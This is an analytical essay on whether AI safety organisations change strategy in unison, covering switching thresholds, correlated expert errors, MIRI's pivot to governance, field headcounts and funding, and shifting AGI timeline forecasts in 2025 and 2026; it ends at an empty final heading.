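# When AI Safety Organisations Change Strategy Together: Correlated Switching and the Loss of Strategic Diversity

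## What does it mean for a field to switch strategy together?

The AI safety field consists of the organisations, funders and individuals working to reduce serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence. These risks include AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and people who use such systems to do large-scale harm. The field is small, with about 1,100 full-time workers in a little over a hundred organisations according to rough counts for 2025, which probably leave out many academics who do similar research under another name.

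AI safety work falls into two broad kinds. Technical research tries to make AI systems safer or easier to check. It includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it behaves. Governance work deals with laws, policies, standards, institutions and public advocacy. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The experts were most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance research.

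An organisation that has to choose among these needs a view on timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some very advanced level. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares three worlds in which AI takes over all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to school and university students looks much less valuable in the 2027 world, because the students will still be studying by then. Detailed plans that rely on existing techniques look best in that world. Evidence about AI capabilities, such as a new model's unexpectedly high score on a difficult test, shifts timelines and can therefore change how an organisation ranks its options. This effect is limited because, as Forethought also points out, many strategies do some good across a range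 of timelines, and a research community assembled for an early date can turn to other problems if the date slips.

### Pivots and thresholds

A pivot is a change in an existing organisation's main strategy. Founding a new organisation also changes the mix of work in the field, but it does not count as a pivot. An organisation's switching threshold is the level of confidence in a claim at which it changes strategy.

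An imaginary organisation runs a ten-year programme to train young researchers. Its directors agree to drop the programme and draft emergency legislation if their confidence that very advanced AI will arrive within five years rises above 50%, which is their switching threshold. Their confidence is 30% in the first year and 45% in the second, so the programme continues. Then new AI models succeed at tasks the directors had thought were years away, their confidence rises to 55%, and the organisation switches to drafting legislation. An outsider who sees only the organisation's actions will see no change for two years and then a sudden one, although the directors' confidence rose more between the first and second years (15 points) than it did just before the switch (10 points).

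Whether 50% is the right threshold for switching depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability of short timelines, G the gain from having switched if timelines are short, and L the loss from having switched if they are long. Switching is better on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p is greater than L/(G + L). If G and L are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the gain is three times the loss, it falls to 25%. Organisations with the same beliefs about timelines can therefore have good reason to switch at different times. One reason their stakes differ, according to Forethought, is that researchers and policymakers who can start work at once have relatively more to contribute if AI arrives early, while funders can spend large sums well only with more time.

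Correlated switching occurs when many organisations change strategy in the same direction at about the same time. Twenty copies of the training organisation, with the same beliefs and the same 50% confidence threshold for switching, would all abandon their students in the same season. If their thresholds were staggered, they would switch one after another as their confidence rose.

### Four causes of simultaneous movement

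Organisations may change strategy together because they have seen the same public evidence. AI companies release models to everyone at once, and test results circulate within hours. A shared response to such evidence can be healthy. If capabilities really have jumped, it would be better for every organisation to react than for none to.

A shared way of interpreting evidence is a separate cause of organisations switching together. A record score on a programming test could mean that AI will soon do research unaided, or only that AI has become good at tasks with answers a computer can check. The score is not enough to tell which interpretation is right, and organisations whose staff learned from the same few writers may all choose the same one without realising they have made a choice.

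In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu separate these two influences formally. They treat an expert's opinion as a weighted sum of pieces of evidence, or cues, plus random noise. Two experts agree more when the cues are correlated with each other and when the experts weight them alike, and noise makes them agree less. The correlation among the cues is central because it can make experts agree even when they rely on different cues. In the simplest case of the formula, there are two cues and each expert uses a different one. Without noise, their opinions correlate exactly as strongly as the two cues do. So an organisation that follows only programming tests and another that follows only mathematics tests will reach similar timelines if the two sets of scores rise together.

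The third cause is a common threshold for switching. Organisations could hold the same view for years and still switch at different times if they required different levels of confidence before acting. If they all wait until the view seems "more likely than not" to be true, they will switch at about the same time, even if opinion has shifted gradually.

The remaining cause is influence from one organisation to another. Directors may change strategy because a respected group did or because a funder advised it, and in the extreme case they may ignore what they know themselves. Four of the 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that many people in the movement did not think enough for themselves. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring". If that is right, asking organisations why they changed strategy will not fully reveal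 how much they copied.

An observer also cannot tell why organisations moved together just by watching them move. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called this the reflection problem. Members of a group may behave alike because each responds to how common the behaviour is among the others, or because they face similar circumstances and have similar characteristics. Manski compares this to watching a person and their mirror image move together, which would not reveal the process at work to someone who knew nothing of optics or human behaviour. Influence is an explanation of the first kind, while common evidence, a common model and a common threshold are explanations of the second. To tell them apart, an investigator needs outside information, above all about who looks to whom. Dated memos would help, as would thresholds that organisations had announced in advance,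 or a group that saw the evidence but had no contact with its peers. The growth of governance work after 2023 presents this problem because public evidence and conversation about it surged at the same time.

### What agreement is worth

Organisations get timelines wrong in two ways. The first is random noise, meaning mistakes that differ from one organisation to the next, such as a misread chart or an unlucky choice of adviser. These tend to cancel out when many organisations pool their estimates. The second is model error, a mistake in the assumptions they all use to interpret evidence. Pooling doesn't remove it because it skews every estimate in the same direction.

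Suppose that very advanced AI is six years away. Twenty organisations share a model that says progress depends on a scientific breakthrough, which adds nine years to every estimate. Each organisation also makes its own independent errors, typically of about three years. Their average estimate will be about 15 years, with noise of only 3/√20, or about 0.7 years. The organisations will be reassured by their close agreement. Adding another twenty organisations with the same model would reduce the noise but not the shared nine-year error. More evidence would not help either if they all explained away each new result for the same reason. The organisations could equally all underestimate the time left, if they took test scores as a direct measure of competence in real jobs.

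The field has held common expectations about general AI that later looked doubtful. Jamie Bernardi, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, recalled the original expectation that general AI would be an agent that reasoned its way to intelligence from first principles and maximised a reward. The systems that arrived got most of their power from enormous amounts of training data. Daniel Filan remembered that many people once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it was the breakthrough of the time. He wondered whether people later focused on language models for the same reason.

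The damage that shared errors do to a consensus has a simple measure. Let N organisations each make an estimate, let every estimate have error variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The average of n fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

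n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives this equivalence between a large dependent group and a smaller independent one. With r = 0.5, 20 organisations count as about 1.9 independent opinions (20/10.5).

| Number of organisations | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
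| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent opinions never exceeds 1/r, however many organisations join, where r is the correlation between their errors. At r = 0.5, the limit is two. If a director sees 19 other organisations change strategy at that level of correlation, their decisions together add less than one independent opinion to the director's own.

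The value of 0.5 is an illustration. Nobody can yet measure r for AI safety organisations' timelines, because the true dates are unknown, but researchers have measured it in settings where they can check the answers. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) used 40 panels of at least ten human experts, who had given probability ranges for quantities with known true values. It compared where the true values fell within different experts' ranges and found a mean correlation of 0.39. By the formula, 20 experts with that correlation count as about 2.4 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same correlation among nine AI language models that classified 1,000 pairs of sentences, and calculated that they counted as 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When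 all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

That last result matters most for a field that moves in unison, because people inside such a field see everyone agreeing. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together on about one in 20 million questions. If the hidden variable behind their answers has a correlation of 0.5 across advisers, they are all wrong on about one in 66.

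The formula assumes that every pair of organisations is equally correlated. It measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority will be right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) stress this second limit in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where their panel of ten AI judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones. They found that when errors concentrate in a subgroup, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions get worse. A correlated group can also be right. In Cooke's data, agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts' agreement about the range in which the truth would fall was associated with accuracy in panels that were accurate on the whole and with error in panels that were not, so agreement is informative only when there is a separate reason to trust the consensus.

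### Strategic diversity

Strategic diversity is how widely a field spreads its effort across strategies that would succeed under different assumptions. Ten organisations drafting ten different bills have little strategic diversity if every bill depends on the same legislature acting within two years. One group preparing for a much later date would add more diversity than an eleventh bill would.

Demographic diversity is distinct from strategic diversity, but it may increase it if staff from many countries and professions bring different assumptions. But those staff may also have learned to read the evidence from the same sources. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found that on one of their test sets, leading AI models from different companies shared errors about as strongly (a correlation of 0.42) as models from a single company (0.40). Adding five weaker models to six leading ones, however,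 doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to fail on different questions. For human advisers, Broomell and Budescu cite a similar result by Hogarth that an expert who lowers a group's average correlation can be a more valuable addition than the expert with the best individual record.

The number of organisations is also a poor guide to strategic diversity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long been the centre of research on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, posted some years ago on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, acknowledged that newer groups such as Redwood Research and Anthropic differed from the institute, but argued that their approaches were correlated with one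 another. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* are some evidence against uniformity, since the experts were more divided on basic questions than the interviewer had expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four thought it would not. However, the interviewer had deliberately looked for a range of opinion, and people who disagree on these questions may still pursue similar work.

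Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use a small calculation to show that whether safety techniques fail independently matters more than how many there are. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten will fail in one case in ten billion. If they fail under exactly the same conditions, the probability stays at 0.1, and nine of the ten add nothing. Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the easiest to apply, which train a model on ratings from humans, on ratings from another AI, or on the labels of a weaker supervisor, shared almost all their weaknesses. The comparison rests on their own judgement and they call it exploratory, but the overlap is plausible because all three techniques fit into the same standard way of building a model.

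Commenters on another forum post, *Uncorrelated Bets*, disagreed about how much a field should give up to have strategies that fail differently. One objected that correlated bets are not bad in themselves. One bad year can ruin an investor who reinvests the winnings, the commenter argued, but most charitable spending helps people directly, so donors should back whatever has the highest expected value. Another replied that people and reputation do compound, and that a movement can lose them. This reply is persuasive for AI safety. Researchers who leave a line of work take its skills with them, and legislators may not listen again to a field that stakes its credibility on one forecast that proves wrong. Dung and Mai make a related case for keeping alignment methods in reserve, to use when conditions change. Estimates of what works best today miss the value of this reserve, since a field can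 switch back only to work that somebody has kept going.

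## Did the AI safety field move to governance together after 2023?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Governance work grew quickly afterwards. Correlated switching from technical research to politics could explain that growth, but so could new organisations or hiring at existing governance groups.

### MIRI's pivot

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked mostly on alignment, certainly switched to governance. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it had changed strategy in 2023. It would try to bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better (MIRI, 2024). It would also explain its view of the danger to a broad audience, mainly to help the policy work. Some research would continue,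 probably at a lower priority.

Bourgon gave two kinds of reasons. Hope for technical research had fallen. MIRI had begun an engineering-heavy research programme in 2017, and by December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, judged that it had "largely failed". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some staff more than they had expected, and these staff came to think that world-destroying AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms.

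Meanwhile, hope for policy had risen. In March 2023 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. The public and policymakers were more receptive to such arguments than MIRI had expected. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The majority leader opened a forum in the US Senate by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

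Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but rated every other plan MIRI knew of lower. MIRI had given up most of its hope for research, so a modest improvement in the political outlook was enough to put policy work first. According to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024), it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, around two years before ChatGPT, and began to move into communications and governance in 2023.

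MIRI is also a poor guide to what a typical organisation would do, because it has changed strategy so often. Its founders started it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and it turned to alignment in about 2003. It focused on building communities from about 2006, on the mathematical theory of idealised agents from 2013, and on engineering-heavy research from 2017. It might well have changed course again in the early 2020s without outside prompting.

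Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected more from persuading scientific advisers and AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. MIRI did create a team of roughly this kind. Harlan Stewart announced in MIRI's newsletter a group to work on the technical side of regulation, which started with Thiergart and one colleague and aimed for five to eight people by the end of 2024.

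Going into 2026, MIRI (2025) was still pursuing its new strategy of working out how to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and winning over policymakers. It had worried that donors who once funded alignment research might not fund this work. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser missed its $6 million target, but that two donors then gave $2.9 million and $10 million. These are large sums for MIRI, which spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Because MIRI is this small, its change of strategy matters more for the signal it sends to others than for the number of staff it moved.

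### What the headcounts show

Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the field at about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time staff. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 600 and 500, so the non-technical share rose from 25% to 45%. The non-technical category is mostly governance and advocacy, with some forecasting and strategy research.

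That is a large shift, but the number of technical staff doubled over the same three years. If many organisations had abandoned technical research, newcomers would have had to make up for the lost staff and then double the total. It is more likely that both kinds of work grew and governance grew faster.

McAleese gives each organisation's founding year and an estimate of its current staff, so his lists show which organisations employ the people he counted in 2025. The table below sorts these people by comparing his two sets of lists. The 2022 figures in brackets exclude the 80 technical and 10 non-technical people he listed as "other" researchers.

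| Groups | Non-technical staff, 2025 | Technical staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| On the matching 2022 list | 166 (76 in 2022) | 223 (197 in 2022) |
| Opened by 2022 but not on that list | 128 | 143 |
| Opened in 2023 or later | 190 | 238 |
| MIRI's policy and communications work | 5 | – |
| Total | 489 | 604 |

About 195 of the 489 non-technical staff work at organisations that McAleese dates to 2023 or later. Five of them work at MIRI, whose advocacy work he lists as if it were a new organisation founded in 2024. The other 190 work at 19 new organisations, and at least 85 of them are government employees, at the European AI Office (50), the UK AI Security Institute (25) and its American counterpart (10). Governments set up these offices for their own reasons, and their staff add to the amount of governance work without having left a technical strategy to do it.

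Organisations founded after ChatGPT's release did not lean towards governance either. Technical groups that opened in 2023 or later employ 238 people, or 39% of all technical staff, and governance groups that opened in the same period employ 190, also 39% of all governance staff.

Most of the tilt towards governance comes from older organisations. The twelve non-technical organisations on both lists grew from 76 people to 166, while the technical groups on the 2022 list, some of which have since closed, grew only from 197 to 223. The Centre for the Governance of AI alone grew from 10 to 40. It was already a governance organisation, so it expanded without changing strategy.

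Apart from MIRI, the lists contain one likely case of partial switching. The Center for AI Safety had ten technical staff in the 2022 list, and five technical and five advocacy staff in the 2025 list. Together, MIRI and the Center account for ten of the non-technical staff in 2025, or 2% of the total.

The lists miss some pivots, including that of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which is on neither. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, it began in 2019 as the Legal Priorities Project, worked on problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, and then decided to work only on AI. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records growth from 20 to 28 core staff in one year, which would put it among the larger organisations in McAleese's table. LawAI did pivot, but it moved into AI from other areas of law and had no technical research to give up. Even if the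 table omits several more organisations of this size, switching would account for only a small part of the growth in governance.

### How far to trust the counts

The non-technical share probably rose less steeply than from 25% to 45%, because the 2022 and 2025 lists differ in scope. Ten of the governance bodies on the 2025 list had opened by 2021 but are missing from the 2022 list, and they now have 107 staff. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the effects of AI on society more broadly. The 2022 list of technical organisations has similar gaps. Counting every missing group at its 2025 size would raise the non-technical share for 2022 to about 34%. Most of these groups were presumably smaller then, so the true 2022 share was probably between 25% and 34%.

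McAleese's estimates for 2022 range widely, from 41 to 203 people for non-technical work and from 99 to 558 for technical work. One reader argued that only about 55 people were doing non-technical safety research at the time. Readers also objected to the 2025 figures. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence pointed out that its 25 staff cover a broad range of topics, and guessed that a quarter of them work on advanced AI. The centre's apparent increase from 4 to 25 staff accounts for almost a quarter of the growth at the twelve older governance bodies in the comparison above. On the technical side, readers thought that the counts for Google DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI were too low. Correcting these errors would make the shift to governance smaller.

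McAleese also plotted the growth of non-technical staff from 2010 to 2025 and found that a straight line fitted it well, although growth quickened around 2023. The straight line does not rule out a sudden collective move. McAleese explained to a reader that his model gives each organisation its present staff from the year it opened, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010 and the Centre for the Governance of AI has 40 people in 2018. If every older governance body had doubled in size in the spring of 2023, the line would look the same. Another reader of the same graphs thought that governance had grown more slowly than technical work even in the last three years, but this observation has the same weakness.

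Neither list tracks individuals. A researcher who left an alignment group in 2023 to join a new policy institute would appear only as growth at the institute. Many people may have changed direction this way, some on the advice of career services such as 80,000 Hours, while the organisations they left carried on as before. The counts are evidence against a mass pivot by organisations, but they don't show how many people switched.

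### Money, papers and recorded pivots

A public dataset compiled in 2026 allows a partial check. It lists 323 events in the field from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, foundings, closures and changes of focus. Governance grants in the dataset rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

The increase in governance funding is less dramatic than it looks. The published series gives no figure for 2019, when the foundation Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. That commitment is about three times the 2023 governance total. Technical safety still received more than governance in 2023, at $24.6 million. The fastest recent growth in governance grants, in percentage terms, came between 2021 and 2022, when they rose from $3.6 million to $10.3 million, almost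 all of it before ChatGPT could have influenced a funder. They then rose to $18.4 million in 2023.

The dataset contains only 11 pivots in two decades, three of them by MIRI. Recent years have many more entries of every kind, partly because the compiler searched them more thoroughly. That more thorough search should have found extra pivots after 2023, so their scarcity is evidence against a wave of switching. However, the dataset would miss an organisation that changed its work gradually without announcing it.

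Foundings are far more common, with 24 in 2024 alone. This only weakly confirms McAleese's picture, because the compiler took many of the new organisations from his list. In a separate and more useful count, safety papers on a large public archive rose roughly ninefold, from 427 in 2022 to 3,813 in 2025. Some of that rise reflects the growth of AI research in general, but an increase this large would be unlikely if the field had abandoned technical work.

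### The plan of 2024

Technical and governance organisations could also move together by coming to rely on the same plan while keeping their separate jobs, and headcounts could miss this. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, argued in April 2026 that something like this had happened. In his series *Have we already lost?*, he described "the plan" as he had understood it in mid-2024 and judged that the community had largely carried it out.

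The first step of the plan was to buy time by having AI companies adopt responsible scaling policies, which are voluntary commitments to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back if the tests find such abilities and safeguards are inadequate. Researchers would then use AI systems that were powerful, but not too powerful, to speed up safety research. The methods for controlling those systems could be improvised, as long as they worked on models able to double or triple research productivity. Finally, people would turn the AI systems' work into technical and political solutions for the more dangerous systems to come. Chan thought that this last step had received the least attention, and that many people hoped to improvise it.

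The assumptions behind these steps were that governments would not halt AI development in the near future, that there might still be enough political will for conditional commitments, and that humans could not solve alignment unaided in the time available. The steps also depended on people being able to get useful work out of fairly weak AI systems and to specify the remaining technical problems clearly enough for those systems to work on them.

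If Chan is right, the line between technical and governance work hides some of the coordination. The plan called for investment in evaluations, both to build political will and because a company can't keep a promise to stop at a dangerous ability unless somebody can detect that ability. McAleese counts evaluators as technical staff. He lists 100 of them, at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (technical staff only), and dates all three groups to 2023. Counting those 100 as governance staff would raise the non-technical share in 2025 from 45% to about 54%. Reclassifying all of them goes too far, since evaluations also help researchers understand models, but the size of the shift does depend on whether one classifies people by their skills or by the strategy they serve.

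By 2026 much of the plan's political side had failed. Chan judged that most companies' policices had been weaker than the original vision, and that Anthropic, which had pioneered them, had loosened its own. The US government had become openly hostile to AI safety and made international cooperation less likely. AI had advanced quickly, leaving less time, while ambitious technical research had not produced major results and Anthropic had hired much of the field's talent. The improvised technical methods had fared better. Chan wrote that they still worked at higher levels of capability than some people had expected, and that most of the government institutes and company safety teams had survived.

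A reader replied that this had been the plan of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that another organisation, Lightcone, had put much of its work into keeping other plans possible. MIRI's strategy supports the objection. Chan's plan assumed that a halt was not achievable, while MIRI was devoting most of its effort to bringing one about. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post from 2026, describes the same division between people who work for a strong international slowdown and people who try to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even in a race. It adds that opinions cluster partly because people are more connected to those who already share their views. This suggests that strategies are strongly correlated within circles and less so across the field.

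The two plans made opposite assumptions about whether a worldwide halt is feasible, but both depended on the US government. A halt needs its agreement, and conditional commitments are much weaker without a government willing to back them. The change of administration in 2025 therefore damaged both plans. For strategic diversity, this shared dependence matters as much as the disagreement about feasibility.

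### Do the dates fit a response to ChatGPT and GPT-4?

If the two models prompted a common response, governance organisations should have multiplied soon after the models appeared. The founding years in McAleese's 2025 lists give a rough test of this. The table leaves out MIRI's entry for 2024, and the last row covers only part of 2025 because McAleese compiled the lists in September.

| Year | New non-technical bodies | New technical groups |
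|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 3 |
| 2021 | 2 | 9 |
| 2022 | 4 | 14 |
| 2023 | 7 | 10 |
| 2024 | 10 | 15 |
| 2025 (to September) | 2 | 5 |

The number of new technical organisations had already surged before ChatGPT could have caused it. The number of new governance organisations rose afterwards, from four in 2022 to seven in 2023 and ten in 2024. This is about the delay one would expect if people reacted to the events of early 2023 and then needed time to raise money and hire. The numbers are small, and the non-technical list gives no closing dates, so it may omit older organisations that have since closed. Even so, the timing fits a shared response by founders and governments better than it fits a general expansion of the field.

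It is a poorer fit for the organisations that switched. MIRI had begun its retreat from research by 2021. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety described his change of direction in a comment on *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a forum discussion of why so few people had prepared for public attention. During 2022, before ChatGPT was released, he had cut back his technical work substantially in favour of outreach. He already expected AI models to pass a certain level on a broad test of knowledge in 2023, and thought Google would then see AI as a threat to its search engine. By then he had also met well-connected people at a party who were growing anxious about AI. He then held back a finished paper on AI risk for months so that it would appear after GPT-4.

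Others in the same discussion did react to the sudden change. One commenter, who had chosen to work inside an AI company, had long expected alignment to become mainstream but was surprised by how quickly it happened. If he had foreseen this, he would have wanted the community to prepare large requests for governments in advance. Another argued that the field had been too small before 2023 to divert researchers into public outreach, when voters cared far more about the economy and health care. On this view, evidence about AI's capabilities mattered less than evidence that politicians would now listen.

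MIRI's reasoning supports the same conclusion. Its staff already had short timelines, and in an autumn 2023 poll most of its researchers gave a median of nine years until general AI. GPT-4 made some of them more pessimistic, but it was the public's reaction that made policy seem worth trying. Organisations with quite different timelines could have drawn the same conclusion from that reaction, so a common move into governance after 2023 would not show that they agreed on when advanced AI would arrive.

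The field was also partly responsible for the public's reaction. Yudkowsky's article helped start the conversation, and the Center for AI Safety organised the statement on extinction that Bourgon later cited as a reason for hope. A group that entered governance in late 2023 because politicians had started to listen was responding to public evidence that other safety organisations had helped produce. Manski's reflection problem already makes it hard to tell from outside whether organisations are responding to common evidence or influencing each other, and in this case the two were partly the same.

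## Did organisations move together again on timelines and interpretability in 2025 and 2026?

Forecasters shifted their timelines back and forth between late 2024 and August 2026, and two leading interpretability teams moved away from an old goal. Both episodes are easier to study than the growth of governance work after 2023, because the people involved published dated forecasts or explained what had changed their minds. Their explanations may be incomplete, since people don't always notice when they are following others.

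### Timelines shorten, lengthen and shorten again

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Its successor, o3, soon followed. Wiblin (2026) describes the reaction in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that the company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years.

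That April the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The people who wrote it thought events would probably move more slowly than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists past median forecasts from two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Each median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to exist. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table also includes the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, as Wiblin reports it. Metaculus defines general AI differently, so it is easier to compare how its forecast moved with how theirs did than to compare the dates themselves.

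| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | July 2031 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | November 2033 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | – |

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved in opposite directions in early 2025, when excitement about reasoning models was at its height. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved a year later in February, mainly because he accepted an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had developed about the gaps between doing well on tests and doing the real job. Lifland's moved a year earlier by April, because two versions of the group's forecasting model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman AI programmer. The difference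 between their medians shrank from 11 years in January 2024 to three years by April 2025. Some of that convergence was social, as Lifland attributes part of an earlier change, in mid-2024, to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

Both then lengthened their timelines in the second half of 2025, as did Metaculus. Wiblin gives several reasons for the change. AI companies had trained reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. People had hoped the skill would carry over to messier work such as organising an event, but it mostly did not. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from letting models think for longer, which costs money with every question. The researcher Toby Ord estimated that the new kind of training might be only a millionth as efficient, per unit of computing power, as learning to predict text.

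Part of the lengthening came from changes to the forecasting model rather than from new AI systems. The first *AI 2027* model had left out the growing difficulty of finding further improvements in AI, and according to Wiblin, adding it made the group's dates one to two years later. Lifland also cites corrections to the model. The forecasters found the omission by examining their assumptions, and more test scores would not have revealed it.

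Opinion had shifted again by the time Wiblin's episode came out in February 2026. Programmers who tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 found that it could carry out substantial projects alone. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) called the February episode possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". He had shortened his own timelines by about a year and thought this was typical of the people he read. In March, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working in the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

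The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI forecasts about a year and a half earlier. It relied most on data from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. Length here is the time a human professional would need. Both forecasters had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months. In the update, Kokotajlo now estimates 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

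In August the AI Futures Project again shortened its timelines slightly. It used three methods to forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. One method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that it needed to reach 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. The other two methods extrapolate METR's task lengths and AI companies' revenue.

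The three methods gave nearly the same answer, which struck Kokotajlo and made him somewhat more confident. But the methods are less independent than he suggested, because he guessed the inputs to all three and chose the five-month doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The group tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but accepts that it may have unconsciously favoured inputs that fit its existing views.

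### New evidence or a new interpretation?

Opinion reversed direction twice while one broad measure of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index, kept rising. By Wiblin's account, the index, which combines results from 40 tests of AI, rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, sped up by a factor of two or three when reasoning models arrived, and kept that pace into mid-2026. Forecasters had real news to absorb, including the sudden usefulness of programming agents, but much of the swing in late 2025 came from how they interpreted a trend that had not slowed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* supports this. It reports that forecasters somewhat overestimated the year's progress, but argues that, as a group, they had little reason to change their views because of it.

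They also drew on the same few sources. Wiblin recalls that a series of interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about abilities AI still lacked dominated industry discussion in late 2025, and he calls METR's chart perhaps the most-watched graph in AI. He had relied on the argument that AI was becoming too expensive to run, but withdrew much of it in July after a Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks found that AI still cost only about 3% as much as human labour, even as the tasks grew longer. An organisation that had changed its plans because of that argument would have acted on a mistake that many of its peers were also making.

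The forecasters still did not all agree. Lifland's median was about four years later than Kokotajlo's throughout the first half of 2026. Some researchers at AI companies never lengthened their timelines, and the AI Futures Project noted in April that they were repeating their early dates with more conviction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to have clearly falsified Anthropic's prediction by the middle of that year. Epoch AI points out that people who agree about future test scores can still disagree about timelines, because they differ on how much the scores mean. That is a large part of the disagreement between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

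The forecasts therefore show correlated beliefs, to which shared evidence, a shared model and personal influence all contributed. They are better evidence than the 2023 headcounts in one respect, because Kokotajlo and Lifland recorded whose arguments had changed their views. But the two belong to the same organisation and built their model together, so their agreement is weak evidence of how closely separate organisations follow one another.

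### Which organisations changed their plans?

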